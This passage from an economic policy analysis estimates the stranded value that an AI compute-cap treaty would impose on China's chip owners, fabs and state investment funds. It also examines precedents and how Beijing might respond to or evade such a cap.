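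Huawei's chips also compare better with Nvidia's in inference than in training. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that matching one Nvidia GB300 takes three to five Ascend chips in inference, but eight to ten in training. This is because inference depends more on memory speed, where Huawei is closer to Nvidia than it is in arithmetic. A cap would therefore take away training, the use that suits Huawei's chips least.

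DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips fits this pattern. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's technology. DeepSeek still used Huawei's chips for inference, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025). Huawei's role in inference was limited at first, though. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware.

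Chinese chips have done more training since then. In June 2026 a team that included Huawei finished post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Much of post-training resembles inference, because the model generates many trial answers and other models score them. But this team also updated every parameter, which requires the chips to stay synchronized.

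Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, did the harder job of training a large model from scratch. It trained the model, LongCat-2.0, on 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the training used about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit, and took about 33 days. They think the chips were probably Huawei's older 910B or something similar.

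DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, still appear to keep Nvidia hardware for their most important runs, but the share of Chinese chips used for training is probably rising. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of the earlier schedule (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The "DT" in its name stands for "decode" and "training" (ServerNews, *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти*, 2026).

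### The loss on one year's accelerators

Nobody publishes the share of Ascend chips that train models, so an estimate has to begin with assumptions:

stranded value = V × t × (1 − m)

V is the value of the chips, t is the share of that value that comes from training, and m is the share of the training value that owners can recover by switching the chips to inference or to smaller, legal training runs.

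Huawei expects to sell about $12 billion of AI processors in 2026. Suppose that the chips are worth what buyers paid, that 40 percent of their value comes from training and that two thirds of that work can move:

12 × 0.40 × (1 − 2/3) = $1.6 billion

That is 13 percent of what the chips cost, or about a fifth of SMIC's planned capital spending for the year. The next table gives the loss in billions of dollars for different values of both shares.

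| Share of value from training | One third can move | Two thirds can move | Nine tenths can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The 40 percent figure is probably too high. If nobody trains on the 950PR, all training has to run on the 910C and the 950DT, which make up about 57 percent of the computing capacity Huawei will produce in 2026. For training to use 40 percent of the total, those chips would have to spend about 70 percent of their time on it, but customers also use them for inference.

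The two-thirds figure is harder to judge. LongCat's 33-day final training run would occupy its cluster for only 9 percent of a year. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a final run may take a fifth or less of the computing that goes into developing a model. Most of the rest goes to experiments, many of which would be small enough to stay below the limit. But labs run experiments largely to prepare for a big run, so banning the big run would make many of the small ones pointless. Older chips are also a poor fit for inference. The 910C uses roughly three times as much energy per token as the 950DT.

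The formula leaves out the price of inference. If the chips that stopped training pushed down rents for everyone, owners would also lose on the work they kept:

total loss = V × t × (1 − m) + p × (V − V × t × (1 − m))

where p is the fall in rents. A 10 percent fall would raise the loss from $1.6 billion to $2.6 billion, and a 30 percent fall would raise it to $4.7 billion. So the future of inference rents matters at least as much as the training share.

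If rents instead rose by about 15 percent, less than Chinese H100 rents rose in the recent shortage, the gain on the permitted work would cancel the $1.6 billion loss. A treaty that combined a training limit with a production quota could make chips scarce again, and the owners of existing chips might then gain overall while the factories lost. The table therefore rates the quota and a production halt as gains for installed chips. It rates a research ban as a gain too, because a ban would delay the better chips that make existing ones obsolete.

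Morgan Stanley expects Huawei to take 62 percent of the domestic accelerator market in 2026, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. If that is a share of revenue, the whole market is worth about $19 billion, and the same assumptions give a loss of $2.6 billion. Official figures imply that about 2.2 million H100-equivalents were installed in China in June 2026. At Huawei's price of roughly $13,600 per H100-equivalent, that stock would cost about $30 billion new, and a cap would strand about $4 billion of it. The stock includes Nvidia chips, which do more of the country's training, so domestic chips make up a smaller share of the loss than of the stock.

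All these figures depend on the training limit being 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in Control AI's later plan, the loss from the training limit would be close to zero. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took an estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training, so China's largest runs could grow about fortyfold before reaching that limit.

### How a chip's short life shrinks the loss

Scher and colleagues write that AI chips typically last only a few years. The table shows the loss in billions of dollars if a cap arrives later, assuming that the chips sold in 2026 work for four years and the discount rate is 6 percent. It uses the 13 percent from the base case. In one version the chips earn the same amount each year, and in the other their earnings fall by 30 percent a year as better chips arrive.

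| Cap takes effect | Value left, level earnings | Loss | Value left, falling earnings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At purchase | 12.0 | 1.6 | 12.0 | 1.6 |
| After 1 year | 9.3 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| After 2 years | 6.3 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| After 3 years | 3.3 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| After 4 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a new generation of chips every year, it is more natural to assume that a chip's earnings fall over time. The 960DT will move 9.6 terabytes a second to and from memory, 2.4 times as much as the 950DT. Scarcity can outweigh this effect for a while, as it did for the H200 systems that gained value in use. Actual losses would probably shrink even faster than the table implies, because owners tend to move training to their newest chips and use the older ones for inference.

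The loss a cap would cause on chips already bought shrinks over time, but China keeps buying new ones. Huawei's AI revenue grew by 60 percent between 2025 and 2026. If it grew by 60 percent again the next year, the remaining value of the Ascend chips sold since the start of 2025 would rise from about $18 billion at the end of 2026 to $32 billion at the end of 2027, assuming the chips' earnings stay level. The loss from a cap would rise from $2.4 billion to $4.3 billion over the same period. Delaying the cap would reduce the total loss only if sales stopped growing, which a shortage of Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) might cause.

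### Whether inference demand would hold up

The base case moves two thirds of the training work to inference, which amounts to about 400,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that it had been allocated about 16,000 Ascend chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that this many chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with the large V4-Pro model, or 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash. At the same rates, the 400,000 chips could process an extra 78 to 120 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, or 275 to 425 trillion if they mostly ran V4-Flash.

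China used about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. Demand would have to grow by 55 to 300 percent from that level to absorb the chips. It grew by 40 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and at that pace the chips would be in use within four months to a little over a year. If growth stopped when models stopped improving, many of the chips would never be used.

Growth in demand would probably slow, because demand has tended to follow new models. DeepSeek's V4 brought the orders that pushed up the price of the 950PR. The version of V4-Flash released in the summer had the same architecture and size as the April preview, but after more post-training it beat the preview of the larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent benchmarks. Improvements like that let customers use models for work that models could not do before, and a cap would prevent many such improvements.

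Better software could also let each chip produce more tokens. Epoch AI cites tests in which a change of serving software raised an Nvidia system's output almost fivefold. Because many companies serve the same free models, they would probably have to pass the saving on to customers to compete. Lower prices would increase use, but owners would earn more only if use grew faster than prices fell. MIRI's draft would also restrict some research on inference algorithms, which would slow these software improvements.

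However, Chinese suppliers are far from meeting current demand. Peddie reports that Huawei admitted at its September 2026 conference that it could not make enough chips. Companies also take years to build a new tool into their work, so use of a model would keep spreading after it stopped improving. Much of the Chinese industry already earns its money from the use of existing models. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, notes that Chinese developers release open models to win users and then sell those users cloud and support services.

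Labs that could no longer train larger models would have a reason to spend more on inference, because a model can often give a better answer if it reasons for longer, which takes more tokens. Exports are another source of demand. The first cluster built on the 950DT opened in November 2026 to serve overseas customers and cost 1 billion yuan, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). MIRI's draft would let customers in countries outside the treaty rent monitored chips remotely, though MIRI suggests that governments could ban this.

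Demand looks fairly safe for a year or two after a cap and uncertain after that, but the later years account for less of a chip's value. If rents halved from the third year onwards, owners of the 2026 chips would lose a further $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion, depending on how fast earnings would have fallen anyway. That would at least double the base estimate of their losses but still leave them with roughly two thirds of what they paid.

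### Clusters that depend on fast links

A large cluster is worth more than the same chips in separate servers because a network joins them. Training depends on that network more than other uses do. Many recent Chinese models add to the traffic because they send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, which are often on different chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the technical paper on post-training V4-Pro with Ascend chips, lists this traffic between experts among the main strains on the system.

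Suppose each training step on a cluster takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20 of communication. If inspectors cut link speed to a tenth, communication would take 200 milliseconds and the step would take 300 instead of 120, so the cluster would train at 40 percent of its old speed.

Huawei depends on links between chips more than Nvidia does, because it makes up for weaker chips by joining more of them. Nvidia keeps most heavy traffic inside a rack of 72 powerful chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 chips at 400 gigabytes a second each. Huawei's network has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's NVLink, according to Epoch AI. The standard connection that an Ascend 910C would otherwise use is less than a tenth as fast as NVLink.

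Slower links would hurt inference differently, mainly by adding delay. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider a 384-chip system about the right size for serving a model as large as V4, because data need not keep moving between small servers. Huawei says that 96 percent of the messages between experts are only two bytes long, and for messages that short, delay matters more than bandwidth. Inspectors could therefore cut bandwidth without much harm to this kind of inference, but adding delay would do a lot of harm. MIRI's draft permits both restrictions.

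The 50,000 chips in a large training cluster would cost about $400 million at Huawei's average price of about $8,000 each. If 80 percent of their value comes from training and two thirds of the work can move, the training limit would strand $107 million by the loss formula, or 27 percent. If restricted links allow only one third of the work to move, the loss rises to $213 million, or 53 percent.

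Other monitoring rules could reach every accelerator. The draft also lets the technical body cap each chip's arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth, which would directly reduce inference. Each month a chip stayed off because inspectors could not verify its use would cost its owner about 8 percent of the chip's yearly income. The "low" ratings for monitoring assume that such shutdowns are short and that the technical body does not use its powers to limit inference.

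### Factories under a production quota

A training limit alone would affect an advanced fab only by reducing its orders. If the limit cut demand for accelerators by 13 percent, and accelerators used 40 percent of the fab's capacity, the fab would lose about 5 percent of its business before any replacement orders.

A quota would restrict the fab directly. Suppose a fab produces 20,000 advanced wafers a month, about as many as all of China did in early 2026 by Nikkei's count. At the $9,100 per wafer assumed earlier, it takes in $2.2 billion a year. If running costs use up half of that and the fab has ten years left, its value at a 6 percent discount rate is about $8 billion. The loss is then

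stranded value = V × a × c × (1 − f)

where a is the share of earnings that comes from AI chips, c is the cut that the quota makes in AI chip output, and f is the share of the lost earnings that other orders replace.

MIRI's draft would set the quota at enough chips to replace those being retired, plus a modest expansion. China has 2.2 million H100-equivalents installed, so if chips last four years, it would need to replace about 550,000 a year. Huawei alone will make about 880,000 in 2026, so a quota of 550,000 would cut its output by 37 percent. Including the other Chinese chipmakers, with their output estimated from market share, raises the cut to 61 percent. A cut of half is a reasonable middle value.

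With a at 40 percent, c at 50 percent and f at two thirds, the loss is 8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1/3, or about $0.5 billion. This assumes that running costs fall in line with orders, but many don't, because a fab has to maintain its machines and pay its engineers whether or not they are busy. If none of the costs fell, the loss would double. The table gives both versions in billions of dollars.

| Case | Costs fall with orders | Costs stay the same |
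|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| AI chips are 10% of earnings | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Halt in AI chip production | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Quota, and no replacement orders | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Halt, and no replacement orders | 3.2 | 6.4 |

The fab's loss would depend mostly on replacement orders, and the fab would be in a fairly strong position if Beijing pushed Chinese phone makers to leave TSMC. The 10 percent row applies if SemiAnalysis is right about SMIC's capacity.

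HBM lines have a worse fallback. If a wafer of HBM earns twice as much as a wafer of ordinary memory, a halt would send the line back to ordinary memory and cost it half its revenue. A quota that halved HBM output would cost it a quarter. CXMT as a whole would lose much less, because HBM takes only about 9 percent of its wafers in 2026. On the same assumption, a complete switch would cost it about 8 percent of its revenue. CXMT also has large customers for its memory, including ByteDance, which signed a $7 billion supply agreement in 2026.

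A research ban could hurt the HBM lines even without a quota. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the leaders, and if the technical body counted better stacking or higher yields as an advance in making chip components, the lines might never reach their planned output. An established logic fab could keep making its current chips, so its loss from a research ban is listed as low in the table.

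### Why a research ban would hit Phase III hardest

Many of the companies that Phase III of the Big Fund has backed get their value from products they have not finished. A training limit would only slightly reduce their sales, but a research ban would remove most of the reason to own them.

A hypothetical toolmaker's present machine will earn 100 million yuan a year for ten years. Its next machine would cost 400 million to develop and earn 300 million a year from the third year to the tenth. At a 6 percent discount rate, the present machine is worth about 740 million yuan and the next one about 1,260 million after its development cost, so the company is worth about 2 billion. If the ban stops the new machine, the company loses 63 percent of its value. If a training limit cuts sales of both machines by 5 percent, it loses about 6 percent.

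The current value of the fund's shares includes the profit expected from the unbuilt machine, so losing that profit counts here as stranded value rather than a forgone gain.

The total loss depends on how much money is in such companies. Phase III's published deals with known prices add up to 750 million yuan, and a 63 percent loss on those would be about 470 million yuan, or $70 million. If all of the 160 billion yuan that the fund reportedly deployed in 2025 were in companies like this one, the loss would be about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion, nine times the base-case loss on a year of Ascend chips. The investment arms may still hold much of the money, so the loss today would probably be much closer to the lower figure.

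Some of these companies would have other customers. YMTC, the flash-memory maker, already uses hybrid bonding, which joins stacked dies through their copper contacts. Huawei uses it for its folded phone chips. A company that makes bonding machines could sell to both, unless the technical body treated every bonding machine as AI chip equipment.

A ban would stop Nvidia from developing new chips as well. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei would lose its planned chips, but it would be less far behind Nvidia than it can expect to be without a treaty. That would do little for the shareholders of a Chinese toolmaker, although it might matter to Beijing.

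### Computing centres and mature factories

A computing centre's buildings, cooling and grid connection can serve inference as well as training, so a training limit would cost the owner little apart from the loss on any chips. Centres built for training in western China would lose the most value, though most inference can run far from customers.

A production quota is a bigger threat to these buildings, because it would keep halls that lack chips empty for longer. An owner could still rent out the space for storage and ordinary cloud computing, but for less than an AI tenant would pay. An order to destroy chips would leave the most expensive halls, which have liquid cooling and heavy power supplies, without the machines they were designed for.

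Even a complete halt in accelerator production would cost mature-node fabs only their orders for data centres' power and control chips.

### What Huawei would lose if trade reopened

Huawei might have the largest yearly loss of any single company, because MIRI's draft would presume approval for sales of AI chips between member countries. If that ended the American export controls, Nvidia could return to China, where its chief executive says its market share has fallen from 66 percent in 2024 to zero. Huawei now sells more AI chips in China than Nvidia does, its chairman Eric Xu said in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

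Chinese buyers would probably welcome Nvidia back. Epoch AI finds that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. Nvidia's products also remained popular in a July 2026 survey of 60 Chinese executives (Fortune, 2026). The respondents expected Nvidia's share to shrink partly because its H20 chips were becoming harder to find, and reopening trade would remove that reason.

How much Huawei lost would depend on which chips Washington allowed China to buy. Huawei's Ascend 950 and Cambricon's Siyuan 690 already produce 50 to 150 percent more tokens a second than the H20, so H20 sales would do Huawei little harm. The B300 would be much stronger competition.

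Suppose Nvidia could sell the B300 freely, took half of Huawei's $12 billion of sales and forced Huawei to cut its prices by 20 percent on the other half. Huawei's revenue would fall to $4.8 billion. If Huawei makes a 40 percent margin, it would lose $2.4 billion of profit on the sales that went to Nvidia and $1.2 billion from the price cut. The total loss of $3.6 billion a year is more than twice the one-time loss of $1.6 billion that the training limit causes on a year's chips.

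China as a whole would lose much less, and might gain. Huawei's customers would keep the $1.2 billion from the price cut. The $6 billion that they moved to Nvidia would buy about 3.4 times as much arithmetic but roughly the same memory bandwidth. They would therefore save nothing on work limited by memory bandwidth, but for work limited by arithmetic they could get the same computing for about $1.8 billion and save $4.2 billion. After subtracting Huawei's lost profit, China would end up between $2.4 billion a year worse off and $1.8 billion a year better off. These figures leave out the security that Beijing gets from having its own supplier.

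Two things would reduce Huawei's losses. Huawei cannot fill its current orders, so Nvidia's first shipments might go to customers that Huawei had to turn away. A worldwide production quota would also limit how many chips Nvidia could sell.

Beijing could also keep the market closed. Washington granted licences for Nvidia's H200 and Chinese companies placed orders, but Nvidia had not shipped any when Tom's Hardware reported on it in 2026. American rules required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing wants to support its chipmakers but also wants its AI companies to stay competitive abroad. A presumption of approval would stop governments from blocking most sales, but it would not oblige any Chinese company to buy. Unless negotiators also made Beijing drop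 its instructions, Huawei would keep most of its protection.

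## Whether the loss would make Beijing refuse a cap

On the estimates above, a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would strand about $4 billion of the accelerators installed in China, while the three phases of the Big Fund total about $100 billion. Which figure matters more depends on whether Beijing judges a treaty by what it would take away or by what China has already spent.

### Money already spent

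The textbook rule is that a choice should depend only on what differs between the options, not on sunk costs. Signing a cap would not change the roughly 343 billion yuan China has already put into the first two phases of the Big Fund, so by this rule that sum should not affect its decision.

People often break this rule. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked 48 people to imagine running a company that had spent 90 percent of a $10 million research budget on a plane that radar could not detect. A rival had just begun selling a faster and cheaper one. Forty-one of the 48 would have spent the rest of the money to finish the plane. Of another 60 people, who were told of no earlier spending on the plane, only 10 would have put a last $1 million into the same inferior design.

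Arkes and Blumer also sold season tickets for a university theatre at three randomly assigned prices. Buyers who paid the full $15 used about 4.1 of their first five tickets, and those who got a discount used about 3.3. By the second half of the season the difference had largely disappeared. If governments behave the same way, the money Beijing spent in 2014 affects its decisions less than the money it spent last year.

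Governments sometimes reason this way. Arkes and Blumer quoted American senators who argued in 1981 that stopping work on the unfinished Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway would waste the money already invested in it. Personal responsibility seems to make the habit worse. Barry Staw found in 1976 that business students put more money into a failing division when they had made the first investment themselves. Xi Jinping has led China since before the Big Fund existed, so by accepting a cap he would be limiting his own project.

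Even so, the error would have to be very large to make Beijing refuse a cap. If Beijing counted all 687 billion yuan of the Big Fund as a cost of signing, including the money that Phase III's shareholders have yet to pay, the total would be about half a percent of China's 2024 GDP.

Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that it can be rational to take past spending into account. One reason is that past spending can show how much more a project is likely to cost. Suppose a new chip technology would be worth 30 billion yuan, and its total cost is equally likely to be anything up to 100 billion. The expected cost at the start is 50 billion, so the project is not worth starting. But if a government has already spent 60 billion without finishing, the remaining cost is between 0 and 40 billion, or 20 billion on average, so it should carry on. Under other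 assumptions, past spending is a reason to stop, because a long failure can also show that the problem is harder than anyone thought.

Another reason is reputation. Beijing has pressed Chinese companies to move to domestic chips, somewhat to their disadvantage. If it then dropped its chip programme under foreign pressure, those companies would be slower to follow its next industrial policy. A third reason is shortage of money. An indebted province that has built a computing centre can't afford to start something else, so it keeps the centre going.

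These reasons all concern the future, so an estimate could validly count them as forgone gains. A training limit would have little effect on the first, since SMIC could keep improving its processes, while a research ban like MIRI's could stop projects that were nearly finished. The damage to Beijing's reputation would depend on whether Chinese companies saw the treaty as a retreat or as a bargain that also bound the Americans.

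### Who would bear the loss

The loss on installed chips would fall on the companies that own them, such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the state telecom companies. Huawei has already sold those chips and would lose future sales instead.

The shareholders of Phase III would lose most from a ban on chip research. The first two rows of the table are close to a worst case, because they divide the highest estimate above for such a ban, 100 billion yuan, in proportion to each shareholder's stake.

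| Who | What is exposed | Possible loss | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | 17% of Phase III | 17 billion yuan | 0.06% of government spending in 2024 |
| Six state banks | 33% of Phase III | 33 billion yuan | 2.4% of their profits in 2024 |
| Technology and telecom companies | Installed accelerators | About $4 billion | About a third of what Tencent alone spent on equipment and buildings in 2025 |
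| Huawei | Future Ascend sales | $3.6 billion a year if Nvidia returned freely | About 3% of its revenue in 2024 |
| SMIC's shareholders | Advanced lines under a production quota | $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion for a fab making 20,000 wafers a month | SMIC's planned investment in 2026 is $8.1 billion |
| Local governments | Rent, tax and growth figures from computing centres | No public total | Some, such as Guizhou, already have high debts |

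The central government and the big banks could absorb these losses easily. Local governments are the least able to absorb them, and there is also the least data on their holdings. Banks may have further exposure through loans to factories and data centres, but nobody has added up those loans.

SMIC's shareholders have more to fear from a reopening of trade than from a limit on training. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reports that shares across China's AI chip supply chain surged around the start of December because investors expected American restrictions to push Chinese developers towards domestic chips. A treaty that let Nvidia back in could wipe out those gains. Many of the people who lost money would be private investors, and Beijing would have to weigh their complaints against the benefit to Chinese companies that want better chips.

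### Who could block a treaty and who could evade it

China's top leaders would decide whether to sign a cap, and one of them, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, oversees chip policy. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making body. He also leads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission and the small group that directs semiconductor policy, approves mergers and channels research money to companies working on "bottleneck technologies". A bank chairman or provincial governor who disliked a cap could only lobby, while Ding would take part in the decision. His responsibilities give him more reason to fight a research ban than to defend what chip owners earn from training.

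CSIS also expects Beijing to pool chips in very large clusters so that at least one Chinese lab can match American labs. A training limit would defeat that plan, although China would need it less if American labs obeyed the same limit.

People too weak to stop China from signing could still undermine the treaty afterwards. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* argues that Control AI's plan overlooks this. The paper points to local officials, regulators who answer to the party, and companies that often get around weak oversight. Some of its examples support the argument better than others.

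In November 2020 the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, two days before trading was due to start and after Ma had criticised financial regulation in public. The listing would have raised about $34 billion and valued Ant at more than $300 billion. When Ant bought back shares in 2023, it valued itself at less than $80 billion, though regulation was not the only cause of the fall. The case shows that Chinese regulators lack independence, but also that the leadership was willing to impose an enormous loss on one of the country's most powerful companies. That is a reason to expect that Alibaba or Huawei would obey a cap that Beijing really wanted.

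Air pollution is a better example of local evasion. Under the national plan of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspection teams. Average fine-particle pollution in Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei still fell by almost 40 percent, beating the plan's main target for the region of about 25 percent. That target was a yearly average, so a few years of cheating in some places did not keep the region from meeting it. Under a compute cap, by contrast, one hidden cluster could finish a banned training run within days, and copies of the model would be very hard to recover.

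The critique cites civil nuclear power as a success, since inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work alongside Chinese regulators. But as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China accepts those inspections voluntarily, and only at civil sites it has put on a list. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for factory inspections because it obliges China to admit inspectors to declared chemical plants, which China has done since the 1990s. Neither arrangement gives foreigners nearly as much access to a leading industry's machines as MIRI's draft would require.

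Companies might cheat without any help from officials. The shopping company Pinduoduo put malicious code in its app to collect users' data and interfere with rivals, and Google suspended the app in 2023. A large training run would probably be harder to hide than code, because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Cheating by the central government itself would be harder to deal with. CSIS suggests that Beijing could disguise large clusters by placing them at aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near hydroelectric dams, where heavy power use would attract no attention.

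### Losses that Beijing has accepted before

Beijing's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the clearest case of the government destroying the value of computing hardware. Bitcoin miners run specialised chips that compete to solve numerical puzzles for a reward. In May 2021 a State Council committee called for a crackdown, and provinces began closing mining sites within weeks. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from 46 percent in April to almost nothing in July.

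There is no official figure for the loss, but it can be roughly estimated. China's share of mining capacity in April was around 70 million terahashes a second. If the machines were worth $50 to $100 per terahash a second, the whole fleet was worth $3.5 billion to $7 billion. Miners lost only part of that, because they sold many machines or moved them to Kazakhstan and the United States. Beijing therefore accepted a loss comparable to the $4 billion estimate for a training cap, without compensating the owners.

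The ban also shows that local interests can survive a central order. By September 2021 the Cambridge data again showed more than a fifth of the world's mining in China, which the researchers attributed to underground operations. Xiao Yi, the party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, had backed a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and had officials disguise the mining in their statistics. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for this and for taking bribes. A sentence that severe would deter many officials from hiding a banned cluster, but Xiao's came years after the mining began.

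Beijing has also let chip projects fail. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, known as HSMC, planned to spend 128 billion yuan on factories for advanced chips. It had reportedly invested 15.3 billion by the end of 2019, when its money was running out. It never made a commercial chip. The district government took over the company in November 2020 and dismissed the staff a few months later.

Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed group that had bought chip companies with borrowed money, was a much bigger problem. It had about 200 billion yuan of liabilities when it defaulted on a bond in November 2020. Investors led by two Chinese funds took it over in 2022 for 60 billion yuan, and the old shareholders, including Tsinghua University's holding company, lost their stakes. Creditors recovered much of their money, so the liabilities do not measure the loss. YMTC, the memory maker that Unigroup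 had controlled, kept running and soon received about 49 billion yuan of new capital, mostly from state investors. In 2025 a court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

In July 2022 investigators announced an inquiry into the Big Fund's general manager, Ding Wenwu, and several executives of the company that managed its money. They did not publish a total for the losses. Less than two years later Beijing registered Phase III of the fund, which was slightly larger than the first two phases combined.

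These cases show that Beijing will write off large sums and punish the people responsible. They are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a cap, because Beijing wanted to end cryptocurrency mining, which it saw as a financial risk and a waste of power. In chips, it abandoned companies and managers but put even more money into the industry. A training limit would resemble the earlier write-offs, because the factories would survive and some owners would earn less. A ban on chip research would require Beijing to give up its effort to catch up, which it did not do in any of these cases.

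A treaty also differs from a domestic write-off because China would be accepting the loss at a rival's request. Beijing could reverse its mining ban at any time, but to leave MIRI's treaty it would have to surrender or disable much of its chip equipment.

### The H200 and the value of independence

Beijing may care more about ending its dependence on foreign suppliers than about returns on its chip spending. If so, its decision on a cap would depend heavily on whether the terms gave Washington power over Chinese factories, and hardly at all on a loss of a few billion dollars. How Beijing treats Nvidia's H200 chip is a test of these priorities, because Chinese companies want to buy it and every purchase deepens their dependence on an American supplier.

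In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. American officials began reviewing export applications case by case in January 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Beijing then blocked the chips itself. According to the newsletter article *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), Chinese customs agents were told in January to stop H200 imports, and in April the American commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

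In July Beijing relaxed the policy slightly. Officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy some H200s if they said how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might stay below 200,000. In the middle of that month an American commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that Beijing approved only part of what Washington had licensed, since most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

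By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

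The size of the stockpile is uncertain. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either most of the stockpile falls outside that quarter's sales or the two sources overstated its size.

If the figure of 600,000 is right, keeping the chips out is expensive. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile would add more than a quarter to the computing capacity China had in June 2026. It equals about eight months of Huawei's 2026 output. If the chips would last four years, each year in storage wastes nearly $4 billion of their value. A training cap would strand about the same amount across the whole country, but only once. With a third as many chips, the waste would still exceed $1 billion a year. Chinese buyers would probably estimate a larger loss, because the price of a server with eight H200s had tripled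 in a year to more than 6 million yuan.

Beijing may have kept Nvidia's H200s out to protect Huawei's sales, which would mean it did care about returns, but the timing counts against this. Huawei could not fill its orders in 2026, so H200s would have taken little business from it that year. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that buyers like DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Protection makes more sense as a way to stop Chinese developers from relying on Nvidia's software again. That concerns future independence as much as profit, so the two motives are hard to separate completely.

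Beijing has promoted Chinese chips without cutting its companies off from American ones. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, calls this a "portfolio approach" in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* (2026). The government told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese makers, and told chip factories to buy half of their tools at home. But Chinese companies kept using American chips, often in data centres abroad. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. At list price, those orders come to over $35 billion, nearly three times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026. If Beijing had cared only about independence, it would probably have discouraged orders on that scale.

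Beijing's exceptions for the H200 are the part of the episode most relevant to a cap, because they relaxed its policy for training, the activity a cap would limit. Officials wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips but were willing to let in H200s for training. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the July decision as temporary relief for a training bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the aim. Beijing seems to care more about frontier training than about chip owners' earnings, and the estimates of stranded value leave out its concern for training.

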